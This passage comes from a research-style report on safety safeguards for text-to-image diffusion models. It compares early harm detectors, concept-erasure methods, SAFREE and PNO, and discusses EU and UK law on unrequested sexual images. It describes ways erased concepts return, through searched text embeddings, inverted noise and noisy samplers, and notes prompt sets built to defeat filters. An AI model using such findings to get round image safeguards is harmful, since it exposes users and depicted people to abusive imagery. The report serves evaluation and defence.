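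People labelled the finished images in the test set, so the labels reflect what each seed produced. The researchers report the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe images a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. FlowGuard scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on five models from its training and between 0.74 and 0.88 on four others. It missed about a third of the unsafe images from Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, two models it was not trained on, so a service would still need an image filter at the end.

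*SafeRedir* (2026) reports that detectors that use only the latent are right about 50% of the time in the first steps, no better than guessing, because the latent is still almost pure noise. IGD and CSTI both do well at step 5, but they use the network's response to the prompt, which carries information about the text from the first step onwards. Their early accuracy may therefore come largely from the part of the signal that is the same for every seed.

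*InGuard* avoids some of the noise by checking the network's current estimate of the finished latent, at or a little before the halfway point of the run. Averaged over three categories of harm, its detector's F1 score was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points below that of a classifier for finished images. This suggests that a detector can usefully judge the image itself by the middle of a run, though not necessarily in the first few steps.

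#### CSTI and tests on newer models

Li, Wu and colleagues propose CSTI, which uses the two calculations that classifier-free guidance already makes at each step, one with the prompt and one without it. CSTI subtracts the internal signals of one calculation from those of the other and summarises the difference at steps 5, 10 and 15 with simple averages. A linear classifier makes a single decision after step 15. Training the classifier requires examples of the harmful concept and of safe content, but no prompts designed to evade filters.

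The researchers compared CSTI with older detectors on five models, setting each detector to flag 5% of ordinary benign prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, IGD caught 90.8% of the unsafe inputs and Wukong caught 84.2%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their rates fell to 75.9% and 77.6%. Across all five models, CSTI caught 92.4% to 95.8%, and the text-only filters caught 25% to 43%. Older detectors therefore need retesting whenever a developer changes the image model.

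With Stable Diffusion 1.4, CSTI flagged 5.3% of the benign prompts that resemble unsafe ones. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it flagged 8.3%. Both rates were about half of IGD's or less. The researchers got these results after adapting both detectors with 200 similar prompts, so the detectors might raise more false alarms in a product whose users write a different kind of borderline prompt.

CSTI is designed to stop risky inputs whether or not they would have led to a harmful picture. It applies the argument from intent with better information about how the model interprets the prompt. This suits deliberate requests for forbidden content. But if CSTI stops a mixed prompt with every seed, it blocks the same safe images as a prompt filter.

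None of these papers reports the most direct test of whether a detector responds to the seed, which is to compare its risk scores for a safe run and a harmful run of the same prompt. A detector that responds only to the prompt would score the harmful run higher about half the time. The Wukong dataset has ten labelled seeds per prompt and already contains suitable pairs.

#### Savings and limits

Early detection saves computation only on the runs it stops. CSTI shortened those runs by 61% to 72%. If a service stops 2% of its runs and saves two thirds of the time on each, its total computation falls by about 1.3%, minus the computation the detector uses on the other runs. The saving is much larger for a service that receives many risky prompts.

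Such checks are harder to use with fast models. A single-step model such as SDXL Turbo has no intermediate step at which to stop. CSTI also needs a model that makes both guidance calculations, which some fast models avoid to save time. For these systems, checking the finished picture is simpler.

All of the failure rates above assume that the starting noise is drawn at random. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that tampering with the source of the random numbers can steer the images without changing the model files, so a service must also protect that source.

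## Removing concepts and steering the noise

Filters leave the image model as it is and block some of its output. A developer can also change the trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen object, style or kind of content. Researchers call this concept erasure. It avoids having to filter the training data and retrain the model from scratch.

Most methods for removing a concept target its name. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) uses a formula to rewrite the cross-attention weights so that the unwanted word has either the effect of another word or no effect. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the network further until the name no longer leads to the concept. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *SAFREE* that such an edit takes about one second with UCE and 75 minutes with ESD.

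After the edit, the prompt "a church" may produce a street with no church. The word no longer makes the model draw a church, but other words or an unlucky starting noise may still do so.

### Erased models with ordinary seeds

*Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk et al., 2025) compared nine methods for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often a detector found nudity in images generated from I2P prompts, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, lower is better) for images generated from ordinary captions.

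| Method | Images with nudity | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 100% | 17.0 |
| FMN | 88.0% | 16.8 |
| SPM | 54.9% | 17.5 |
| UCE | 21.8% | 17.1 |
| ESD | 20.4% | 18.1 |
| MACE | 9.2% | 18.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.7% | 19.2 |
| SalUn | 1.4% | 33.5 |
| Scissorhands | 0% | 129.3 |
| EraseDiff | 0% | about 233 |

Scissorhands and EraseDiff removed all detected nudity but also ruined ordinary pictures. MACE and AdvUnlearn did much less damage, and some nudity remained.

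The unedited model's score of 100% suggests that the test kept only prompts for which this model had already produced nudity. This selection makes every edit look more effective than it is. Suppose a prompt gives nudity with 40% of seeds and enters the test because one image showed it. If an edit only makes the model draw a different picture, the rate will tend to fall from 100% to 40%, even though the edit hasn't erased the concept of nudity. In the test by Yoon and colleagues, the unedited model scored 17.8% on I2P. ESD reduced this only to 14.0% and UCE to 10.3%, while MACE reduced it to 2.3%.

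*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 20 pairs of prompts and ten seeds for each concept. In 21% of 15,600 cases, the original model drew the concept cleanly and the edited model still drew it. This figure may include edits that failed on nearly every image, so it doesn't show how often a new seed alone brings a concept back.

A small test can easily miss occasional failures. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) measures success on 100 images of the erased concept, generated with DDIM. Even if all 100 are clean, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%.

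The choice of sampler may matter even more. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) erased ten kinds of object and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. On plain prompts, models edited with UCE and two versions of ESD produced the erased concept in 1.0% to 4.4% of images. With DDPM, which adds fresh noise as it runs, the rates were 13.0% to 20.4%. DDIM at η = 1, which should behave almost identically to DDPM, gave 13.8% to 20.6%, so the rise is unlikely to be a chance result of one run. An edit that passes a test with a deterministic sampler may therefore fail in a product that uses a different sampler.

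Erasing one word can also leave a model able to generate images from related words. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) compared edited and unedited models on 5,056 prompts, using the same four seeds for both, and found that erasure generalises poorly beyond close neighbours of the target.

### Avoiding a concept or losing it

Lu and colleagues distinguish between avoidance and removal. An edit that works by avoidance redirects the model when it receives the concept's name, but the model can still draw the concept. An edit that works by removal makes pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the input.

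To tell them apart, the researchers gave erased models more help than a plain prompt. In one test, a program searched for a text embedding (the numbers that represent a piece of text) that would bring the concept back. In another, the original model ran the first five of 50 steps and the erased model finished the picture. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, and how often it recognised concepts the edit was meant to preserve.

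| Method | Plain prompt | Searched embedding | Picture begun by original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| ESD, whole network | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
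| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful on plain prompts, but the other tests separate them clearly. UCE, RECE and ESD mostly make the model avoid the concept, while gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on pictures of the concept, comes closest to removing it. The methods that resist the searches also do the most damage to unrelated concepts.

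The results for unfinished pictures fit the idea that valleys split during generation. UCE seems to change which valley a path enters, but the edited network can still finish the picture if another model has already taken the latent into the old valley. STEREO resists this when the original model runs the first five steps, but its rate rises to 21.2% when the original model runs the first ten.

Another test is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers cut a square out of pictures of the erased concept and had each model fill the hole. The classifier still recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. But the hole covered only 19% of the picture, so the classifier could often have recognised the object from the unchanged part.

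Lu and colleagues also used a sampler that adds more noise than usual. They generated 24 images per prompt and kept the one that best matched the concept. For the cross-attention version of ESD, the classifier recognised the concept in 30.7% of these selected images. This is close to an any-hit rate with K = 24. If every prompt were equally likely to produce the concept, and the selection always found an image showing it when there was one, a single image would show the concept 1.5% of the time.

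They support the test with a sketch of a proof that a sampler with added noise has a nonzero probability of generating an erased concept. The argument assumes that traces of the concept survive in some latents and that random noise can move the sampling path close to them. Like the argument about SAGE's distorted pictures, it sets no lower limit on the probability, which may be too small to matter in practice.

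### Finding the noise behind a picture

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) took pictures of the erased concept and used inversion, which runs the sampler backwards, to estimate the starting noise that would regenerate each picture. Then they checked how well the erased model reproduced the picture from that noise and whether the noise resembled a normal draw. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, though not every combination.

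They measured the match between original and copy by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, and treated 25 or more as high quality. To judge the noise, they calculated

$$d=\frac{D(\text{pictures of the erased concept})}{D(\text{unrelated photographs})}$$

where D measures how far the likelihoods of the recovered noise blocks lie from those of normal draws. If erasure had pushed the concept into unlikely noise, d should be much higher than in the unedited model. The table compares ESD with that model.

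| Concept | PSNR, ESD | PSNR, unedited | d, ESD | d, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.2 | 34.2 | 1.45 | 1.37 |
| Parachute | 32.5 | 32.5 | 2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench (a fish) | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Garbage truck | 28.9 | 29.0 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Church | 28.8 | 28.7 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Van Gogh | 27.3 | 27.6 | 1.77 | 1.76 |

Erasure made almost no difference to either measure. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the information persists and that erasing it fully may be intractable.

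Reversibility could also explain the similar scores. With enough small steps, a deterministic sampler is reversible because it turns 16,384 numbers into 16,384 others and two paths can't merge. Nearly every picture then has some starting noise that leads to it, even if the model never learned to draw its subject. Such noise is therefore poor evidence of memory unless it is also normal.

The measure of normality is limited, though. For a block with k entries, the negative logarithm of its likelihood is

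$$-\ln p(z)=\frac{k}{2}\ln(2\pi)+\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2}$$

This formula uses only the length of z, so the measure, like SAGE's normality test, would not detect a faint outline of a church in the noise.

A comparison with unrelated photographs can't settle the question either, since the model presumably saw many similar photographs in training. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore also tested a picture that no model should have learned, a church cut into small patches and shuffled. Inversion worked much worse on it, with a PSNR of 15 compared with 26.3 for the intact church. The reported likelihoods correspond to a noise length of about 133 for the shuffled church and 126 for the intact one, so only the shuffled picture needed noise clearly outside the normal range. This supports their reading, but the evidence is a single, badly scrambled picture. A stronger control would be a model trained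 without any pictures of churches. If it reproduced churches equally well from equally normal noise, the test would be measuring a general ability to copy pictures.

Even a perfect inversion result would not show that random sampling reaches the concept. A distance of 64 is about a third of the usual distance between two random draws, and the chance that a draw lands that close to any chosen block of noise is less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. How often random sampling reaches the concept depends on the share of all starting noise that leads to some picture of it, which inversion doesn't measure.

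The researchers found at least ten noise blocks for each picture they examined. In one example, these lay at a distance of about 152 from the original block, with a standard deviation of only 2.7, and they infer that suitable noise lies on a sphere around it. But distances in 16,384 dimensions are nearly always this regular, and a few points on a sphere reveal very little about how much of the sphere would work.

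### SAFREE: changing the text during a run

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and intervene each time it generates an image. For example, Yoon and colleagues designed SAFREE to weaken the parts of a prompt that lead towards unwanted content.

SAFREE starts from a list of unwanted terms, whose embeddings define a region C of the text space. It removes one token (a word or part of a word) from the prompt at a time and measures how far the rest lies from C. If the distance is more than 1% above the average for the other tokens, the removed token was pulling the prompt towards C. SAFREE replaces that token's embedding p with

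$$p_{\text{proj}}=P_I\,(I-P_C)\,p$$

The matrix $P_C$ picks out the part of p that lies in C, and $I-P_C$ removes it. $P_I$ then projects the result onto the space spanned by the prompt's own embeddings, so that the network receives input that resembles normal text.

The replacement applies only for a limited number of steps:

$$t'=10\times\text{sigmoid}\bigl(1-\cos(p,\,p_{\text{proj}})\bigr)$$

SAFREE keeps larger changes to the text for more steps. But the sigmoid function gives 0.5 for no change and 0.88 for the largest possible change, so the number of steps, after rounding, is always between 5 and 9. The method therefore adapts less than the paper's description suggests. SAFREE also compares the network's features under the old and new text and weakens some of the broad, slowly varying patterns.

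SAFREE chooses the tokens and the number of steps from the text alone, so these choices are the same for every seed. Only its adjustment of the features depends on the latent. SAFREE is therefore better suited to risky prompts than to benign prompts with an unlucky seed, because a benign prompt may contain no suspicious word to change.

On I2P, SAFREE reduced the rate of nudity from 17.8% to 3.4%. MACE reduced it to 2.3%, but its pictures matched ordinary captions less well than SAFREE's. On TIFA, which measures that match using questions about each picture, the unedited model scored 0.803, SAFREE 0.790 and MACE 0.711. On four sets that other researchers had built to defeat safeguards, SAFREE let through 11.4% to 58.5% of the prompts.

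Generating an image took 9.85 seconds with SAFREE, about 45% longer than the 6.78 seconds it took with a model edited by UCE. The safety results are pooled across prompts, so they don't show how often each prompt fails.

### Prompt-Noise Optimization

*Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, PNO, that generates an image and then uses a judge, Q16 in most experiments, to determine whether to intervene. If the judge gives the image a probability above 50% of being safe, PNO returns it unchanged.

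Otherwise, PNO traces the judge's score back through the sampler and calculates how each number in the noise and in the prompt embedding affects it. It adjusts both slightly, generates a new image and asks the judge again, normally for up to 25 rounds. To save rounds, the search begins with the best of five random draws. In symbols, PNO looks for the embedding c and noise τ that minimise

$$5\,[1-f(x_0)]+\lambda\,L_{\text{reg}}(\tau)$$

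Here f is the judge's probability that the image is safe, and τ contains both the starting noise z and the fresh noise added at each step. The second term penalises noise that no longer looks Gaussian. It checks both the average of the entries and the correlations between them, so it can catch some patterns that SAGE's test would miss.

The main test used 331 I2P prompts that had produced inappropriate images more than 90% of the time. Each competing method generated ten images per prompt and kept the safest. Q16 and a panel of four vision-language models evaluated the results, and the panel counted an image as inappropriate if at least two of its models flagged it. The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its prompt, and higher is better.

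| Method | Flagged by Q16 | Flagged by the panel | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, best of 10 | 43% | 31% | 27.3 |
| UCE, best of 10 | 80% | 25% | 20.6 |
| Negative prompt, best of 10 | 17% | 9% | 25.6 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, best of 10 | 9% | 7% | 23.5 |
| PNO, small adjustments | 12% | 8% | 25.8 |
| PNO, large adjustments | 1% | 5% | 23.9 |

A negative prompt lists unwanted content and replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula. Schramowski's Safe Latent Diffusion also steers the guidance away from unsafe concepts.

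PNO makes images safer but less faithful to the prompt. For "a train covered with graffiti", it produced a train without graffiti, which is harmless but off-prompt. Many users would see nothing wrong with the graffiti.

### How far noise alone can go

Peng and colleagues also measured how much safety they could gain just by drawing more seeds. With one image per prompt, Q16 flagged 73% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images. With ten images per prompt, Q16 flagged even the safest one for 43% of prompts. With 40, that fell to 23%, so the other 77% of prompts had at least one image that Q16 accepted. If all prompts had been equally risky, ten draws would have reduced the rate to about 4% rather than 43%, so some prompts must fail with almost every seed.

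A directed search through the noise did little better. When PNO adjusted only the noise, Q16 flagged 20% of the images, and the CLIP score was the same as for the best of 40 (26.7). The search averaged 27.7 rounds, more than the stated limit of 25, so this test must have used different settings. Adjusting only the embedding reduced the share of flagged images to 3% but lowered the CLIP score to 20.8, a weaker match with the prompt.

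The researchers explain that the embedding mainly determines what a picture shows, while the noise determines how it looks. The result for 40 draws suggests that this division is less strict, since new noise alone was enough for most prompts and the rest required a change to the text.

Benign prompts rarely need such a search, because a new seed is usually enough. With ordinary photograph captions as prompts, Q16 flagged 3% of the original images and none after PNO. The average time per image rose only from 2.52 to 2.55 seconds, because PNO does not change images that are already accepted.

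On the difficult prompts, PNO took roughly 25 seconds on average, about as long as generating ten images. It also needs 13 gigabytes of memory instead of 8 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 68 instead of 35 for FLUX. For FLUX, it reduced the panel's rate from 27% to 6%.

### Less harm, or only fewer objections?

A search guided by a judge's score can remove the harm, or it can find a harmful image that the judge misclassifies. SAGE's classifiers made many such errors before its designers added more checks.

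The panel's results suggest that PNO removes much of the harm, because the panel's models were not used in the search. But PNO's lead over Safe Latent Diffusion is only 2 percentage points when measured by the panel, compared with 8 when measured by Q16. The 2-point lead is about seven images out of 331 and could be chance.

In another check, Peng and colleagues ran the search against a different classifier and used Q16 to evaluate the resulting images. Q16 flagged 10% of them, compared with 1% when Q16 had guided the search. Part of this gap may arise because the two classifiers cover different content, but the near-perfect score probably also depends partly on evaluating the images with the same classifier that guided the search.

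Q16 also often misses nudity. On a test set of explicit images, it was right only 45% of the time and detected 26% of the unsafe ones. PNO guided by Q16 would therefore return many nude images unchanged, and an image filter with the same weakness would let them through. The researchers trained a new classifier to detect these images, and with it PNO reduced the rate of unsafe images on sexual prompts from 69% to 2%. But the same classifier guided the search and scored the result, so people or another classifier should confirm the 2%.

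The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Q16 rated UCE's images much worse than the unedited model's, while the panel rated them slightly better. UCE's low CLIP score suggests that many of its images no longer matched their prompts, and Q16's ratings may reflect damage to the images.

The results also lack repeated runs with new seeds. PNO had no flagged images in several of the seven categories, but with about 47 prompts per category, zero failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%.

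### Newer methods

Later methods try to intervene before the image is finished. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) applies a safety score to the model's current estimate of the final image and uses that score to adjust the text embedding during the run. *SP-Guard* (2025) scales its guidance to the estimated risk of each prompt and confines it to image regions likely to become unsafe. Both use signals that depend on the latent, so they can respond differently to different seeds, unlike a fixed change to the text.

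Research on erasure has also begun to account for the starting noise. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests each erased concept with five short prompts and 30 seeds per prompt. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) argues that current erasure methods generally ignore how the noise affects what a model generates, and proposes erasure that is robust to the noise.

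## Content rules and law for images the user did not request

None of these filters and safety methods prevents every failure, so some people will ask for something harmless and get a harmful image. Developers and lawmakers have to decide who is responsible when that happens.

Suppose one seed in 1,000 gives a sexualised image for the prompt "friends at a picnic". If people run this prompt a million times, the model generates about 1,000 such images. If an image filter misses 5% of them, about 50 reach users.

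### Intent, image or precautions

Under a rule based on the user's intent, nobody has done anything wrong, because the user wanted a picnic. The rule protects unlucky users from punishment but gives the provider no reason to reduce the 50 images to five.

Under a rule based only on the image, all 50 are violations, whatever the user typed. Such a rule suits a filter, which only has to decide whether to show a picture, but it is a poor basis for penalties. Someone who generates 100 images from the picnic prompt has a 9.5% chance of at least one sexualised result before filtering, and punishing that person would achieve nothing. To avoid penalties, a provider would have to guarantee a rate of zero, which no test can establish. Even three million clean images would show only that the rate is below about one in a million.

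A rule about precautions requires providers to take reasonable steps to prevent such images. It can distinguish a provider that filters its output but misses a few images from one that never checked. But a provider could satisfy a weak version of this rule by listing measures that don't prevent these images, such as a prompt filter, which passes the picnic prompt every time. The rule therefore works best if providers must also publish failure rates for benign prompts, measured over many seeds.

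A planned British measure shows why rules for users need to consider intent. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*, the communications regulator Ofcom will require platforms to ban users who "generate, upload or share" child sexual abuse material. The measure should take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves it. Uploading and sharing are deliberate, but a user can generate an illegal image by accident. If one benign request in ten million produced such an image, a platform that applied the rule literally would ban about 100 innocent people for every billion images it made. A platform should at least check what a user typed before banning them.

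### What the EU bans cover

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to add two bans that apply from 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

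Most unrequested sexualised images fall outside the ban on intimate imagery. An invented picnic guest is not an identifiable person, and a guest in underwear shows no intimate parts. The recitals (explanatory notes before the articles) also exclude cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a body. Whether the ban covers an image could therefore depend on whether the seed produced a well-formed or badly distorted figure.

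The ban is relevant when the people at the picnic are real. The prompt may name a politician, or the user may upload a photograph of friends and ask for a sunnier sky. A model can also add a real person the user did not name, as early versions of DALL·E 3 occasionally did. The ban on child sexual abuse material is broader in that it does not require an identifiable person, and the recitals mention wholly synthetic material.

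### Purpose, capability or safeguards

Suppose the picnic prompt names a real person and one seed in 1,000 produces an image of that person naked. The amended text treats providers, who put a system on the market, differently from deployers, who use it. The table shows how three possible readings of the ban would apply to the provider.

| Basis for the ban | What the amended text provides | Result for a failure on one seed in 1,000 |
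|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Bans systems intended to generate the material | An ordinary image service is not banned on this ground |
| Capability | Capability alone is not enough | One bad image does not prove a breach |
| Safeguards | Bans systems for which the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lack reasonable and adequate safeguards | The provider's testing and filters decide the case |

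The text therefore covers both a system's purpose and its safeguards. For an ordinary image service, a regulator has to show that the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible and that the safeguards were inadequate. The outcome must also be possible without significant technical modification of the system.

Parliament's earlier draft exempted developers and users who had implemented "effective" safety measures, according to Slaughter and May's *AI omnibus update*, a law firm's summary. Under that wording, a victim could have argued that a single leaked image proved the measures ineffective. The "reasonable and adequate" standard leaves more room for rare failures.

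How much room the law leaves is uncertain. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts state-of-the-art measures that prevent it or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A rate of one in 20,000 after filtering fits the recital but is harder to reconcile with the article. A court can use a recital to interpret an article but not to replace it.

The recital also lists suitable measures, including data cleaning, refusal training, checks on prompts, and filters on the output. Refusal training and prompt checks do little when the prompt is harmless and the seed causes the harmful image. A provider that relies on them alone would struggle to argue that its safeguards are adequate, because image filters are widely available and can catch most of these failures. For a downloadable model, the recital takes into account how the provider releases it,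 which matters because the provider can't force users to keep a filter on.

The article leaves another gap because it requires providers to correct "observed or reported misuse", and a user who asks for a picnic and gets a harmful image has not misused the model. Under the recital, providers should also correct the outcome itself where necessary. Even on the narrower reading, a provider that ignores a report of such an image takes a risk, since it will be hard to claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

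The emphasis on misuse reflects the events that led to the ban, which Seck and Maier describe in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (2026). In late December 2025, the chatbot Grok gained picture-editing features, and users created and shared large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls on X. Those users wanted the images, so the episode is evidence about deliberate misuse, not about harmful images that result from random seeds. Seck and Maier also point out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers such images only once someone shares them on a platform. It therefore does not cover a picture that a user sees and deletes without sharing.

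Deployers face much less legal risk from an unlucky seed. The ban on use applies only to deployers who use the system in order to make the forbidden material, and the recital expressly excludes accidental generation. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that people who use AI privately have no deployer duties under the AI Act, though national criminal law still applies to them.

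Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority called the measure "not a strict prohibition", since it depends on a system's intended purpose and use. Soares (2026) quotes her in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* and reports that in June 2026 many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the measure.

### When is a rare outcome reproducible?

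Neither the article nor its recital gives a failure rate or number of attempts, so "reproducible" could be read in several ways for a picture that appears on one seed in 1,000.

The word could mean that the same inputs give the same picture. Nearly every failure would then count, however rare, because a provider that saved the seed and settings can repeat the run.

It could instead mean that an ordinary user can obtain the picture by repeating the prompt. Ten attempts give only a 1% chance of obtaining it, and an even chance takes about 690. A regulator who tests the finished service needs about 14,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing a failure, because the filter hides 95% of failures. Under this reading, a rare failure could escape the ban even if it reached thousands of users of a very large service.

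A statistical meaning avoids both extremes. If a tester runs 10,000 new seeds and finds ten failures, a second tester with another 10,000 will usually find between 4 and 17. Nobody can predict which user will get the picture, but the rate is repeatable, and a provider with millions of users can expect some of them to get it. This meaning suits a law about products better than the other meanings do, because it concerns how the system behaves across all its users.

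It could also discourage testing if providers could call an outcome unforeseeable because they never looked for it. The qualifier "reasonably" should prevent that if regulators expect providers to test enough seeds to find failures at the rates that matter. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027, and the final version could settle the question by specifying a rate and how to measure it.

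### British offences for tools and images

Under the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it has been a criminal offence since 29 June 2026 to make or supply a tool for generating "purported intimate images", which are fabricated intimate images of a person. A court has to decide whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. A general image service that produces such an image on one seed in 1,000 is unlikely to fit this description.

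If a provider were prosecuted anyway, it could defend itself by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to create such images without consent. This is stricter than the EU's wording because a court could ask about every reasonable step the provider left out. But the offence covers far fewer systems, and the maximum penalty is three years in prison.

A separate offence, not yet in force in August 2026, will cover tools made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. Both offences depend mainly on what a tool is for, so neither is well suited to rare accidents in a general model.

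It is less clear how the law treats a user who receives an illegal image by accident. The Act will make it an offence to possess pornographic images of strangulation, with a defence for people who were sent the image "without any prior request" and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. This defence may not cover a user with a benign prompt, who did request an image, though not the illegal one. The word "sent" also fits a hosted service better than a model on the user's own computer, where nobody sends anything. Another defence covers people with a legitimate reason for having the image, but a user who deletes it promptly will be in a stronger position than one who keeps it.

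Another part of the Act does cover some images that differ from the request. It provides for orders to delete images after certain convictions, including for requesting a fabricated intimate image of an adult. An order can cover the resulting picture of that adult "whether or not it is what was requested". This provision was also not yet in force in August 2026, and it applies only to people whose request was a crime.

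### Testing for images that are illegal to make

For most harmful content, a developer can estimate a failure rate by generating thousands of images and counting the failures, but generating child sexual abuse material may be a crime even in a test. The government's factsheet confirms that British law already bans creating or possessing such images, including AI-generated ones. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that developers could be criminally liable even if they made the images for safety testing.

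Testing how often a model produces illegal images can itself produce them. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 images, none of them illegal. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, a test of that size has a 95% chance of producing at least one illegal image.

In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment that would allow "authorised testers", including technology firms and child safety charities, to assess models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the planned legal defence for testers would also cover offences involving extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

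The amendment led to a ministerial power to permit testing rather than a general permission to test. The factsheet describes the "Technology Testing Defence" as a delegated power for the Secretary of State to permit relevant organisations to possess these image generators for purposes such as testing. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, as DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes. A developer relying on the defence therefore needs to confirm that the power is in force, that ministers have made the regulations, and that its own authorisation covers the planned test.

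In the EU, the AI Act does not apply to testing before a system goes on the market, but the testing must comply with other EU law. The new ban on child sexual abuse material also allows "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, if national law provides a suitable defence. The same test could therefore be a crime in some member states but not others.

These limits affect even tests that use only benign prompts. A harmless prompt about children could, on a rare seed, produce an illegal image, and tests with many seeds are designed to find such rare results. Testers without authorisation should therefore leave prompts about children out of these tests. They can still measure how often benign prompts about adults lead to nudity, but that rate is a poor substitute for the rate with prompts about children, because a developer may have filtered training data and output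 involving children differently.

The seed can also affect which British law applies, because an image's style varies with the starting noise. According to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, an image that looks like a photograph counts as a "pseudo-photograph", while an obviously artificial one may fall under a separate offence for "prohibited images". The lawyer Daniel Jackson sees a grey area between the two, since generated images increasingly range from clearly artificial to highly realistic. Authorised testers therefore need to record how realistic a failure looks as well as how often it occurs.

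### What published cases can prove

OpenAI's report on DALL·E 3 contains one of the clearest published cases of an unrequested harmful image. An early version of the model occasionally produced a suggestive picture from a prompt about a picnic. A benign prompt can therefore lead to an image that breaks a rule. Outsiders can't tell whether the random starting noise was responsible, because they don't have the seed and can't repeat the run.

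The word "occasionally" suggests that the picnic prompt gave different results on different attempts. But DALL·E 3 works from an expanded prompt, so the text may have changed as well as the noise. An expanded prompt that described the woman's dress or pose in detail could have made a suggestive picture much more likely.

The spatter of blood that Stable Diffusion produced for "Person venting frustration" is easier to investigate because anyone can download the model and run the prompt with new seeds. Hao and colleagues traced the blood mainly to the word "frustration", which suggests that the wording contributed. If the blood appeared with 40% of seeds, calling it a fluke of the noise would be misleading, but if it appeared with only 0.1%, the particular starting noise would explain much more.

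An investigator can attribute a public incident to the starting noise only if the seed is disclosed and they know what images the same prompt produces with other seeds.

### What an incident record needs

A provider can collect this evidence automatically. If every image carried a reference number, users could report a bad image without knowing what a seed is, and the provider could look up the details.

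| Entry in the record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Prompt as typed, and any uploaded picture | Whether the user asked for the content or hinted at it |
| Prompt as rewritten | Whether the service added wording that made the content more likely |
| Seed, or the saved starting noise | Whether the same run gives the same picture |
| Model version and any add-ons | Whether the failure belongs to this version |
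| Sampler, number of steps, guidance scale and image size | Whether the settings contributed |
| Software release and device | Why an attempt to repeat the run may fail |
| Verdict and score from each filter | Whether a filter missed the image, or never checked it |
| Content rule in force at the time | Which standard the image broke |

An investigator would first repeat the run exactly. If the same picture appears, the record is complete enough to work with. The investigator would then keep the rewritten prompt and all the settings and change only the seed. If one new image in 1,000 fails, the noise made the difference, although the true failure rate could still be several times higher or lower. If 400 fail, the provider should look for the cause in the prompt or the model. Running the user's original words without rewriting them would then show whether the rewriting raised the failure rate.

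This procedure is unsuitable for an image that may be illegal to create or possess, because repeating the run would create the image again. The provider should instead stop, restrict access to the record and report the matter to the authorities.

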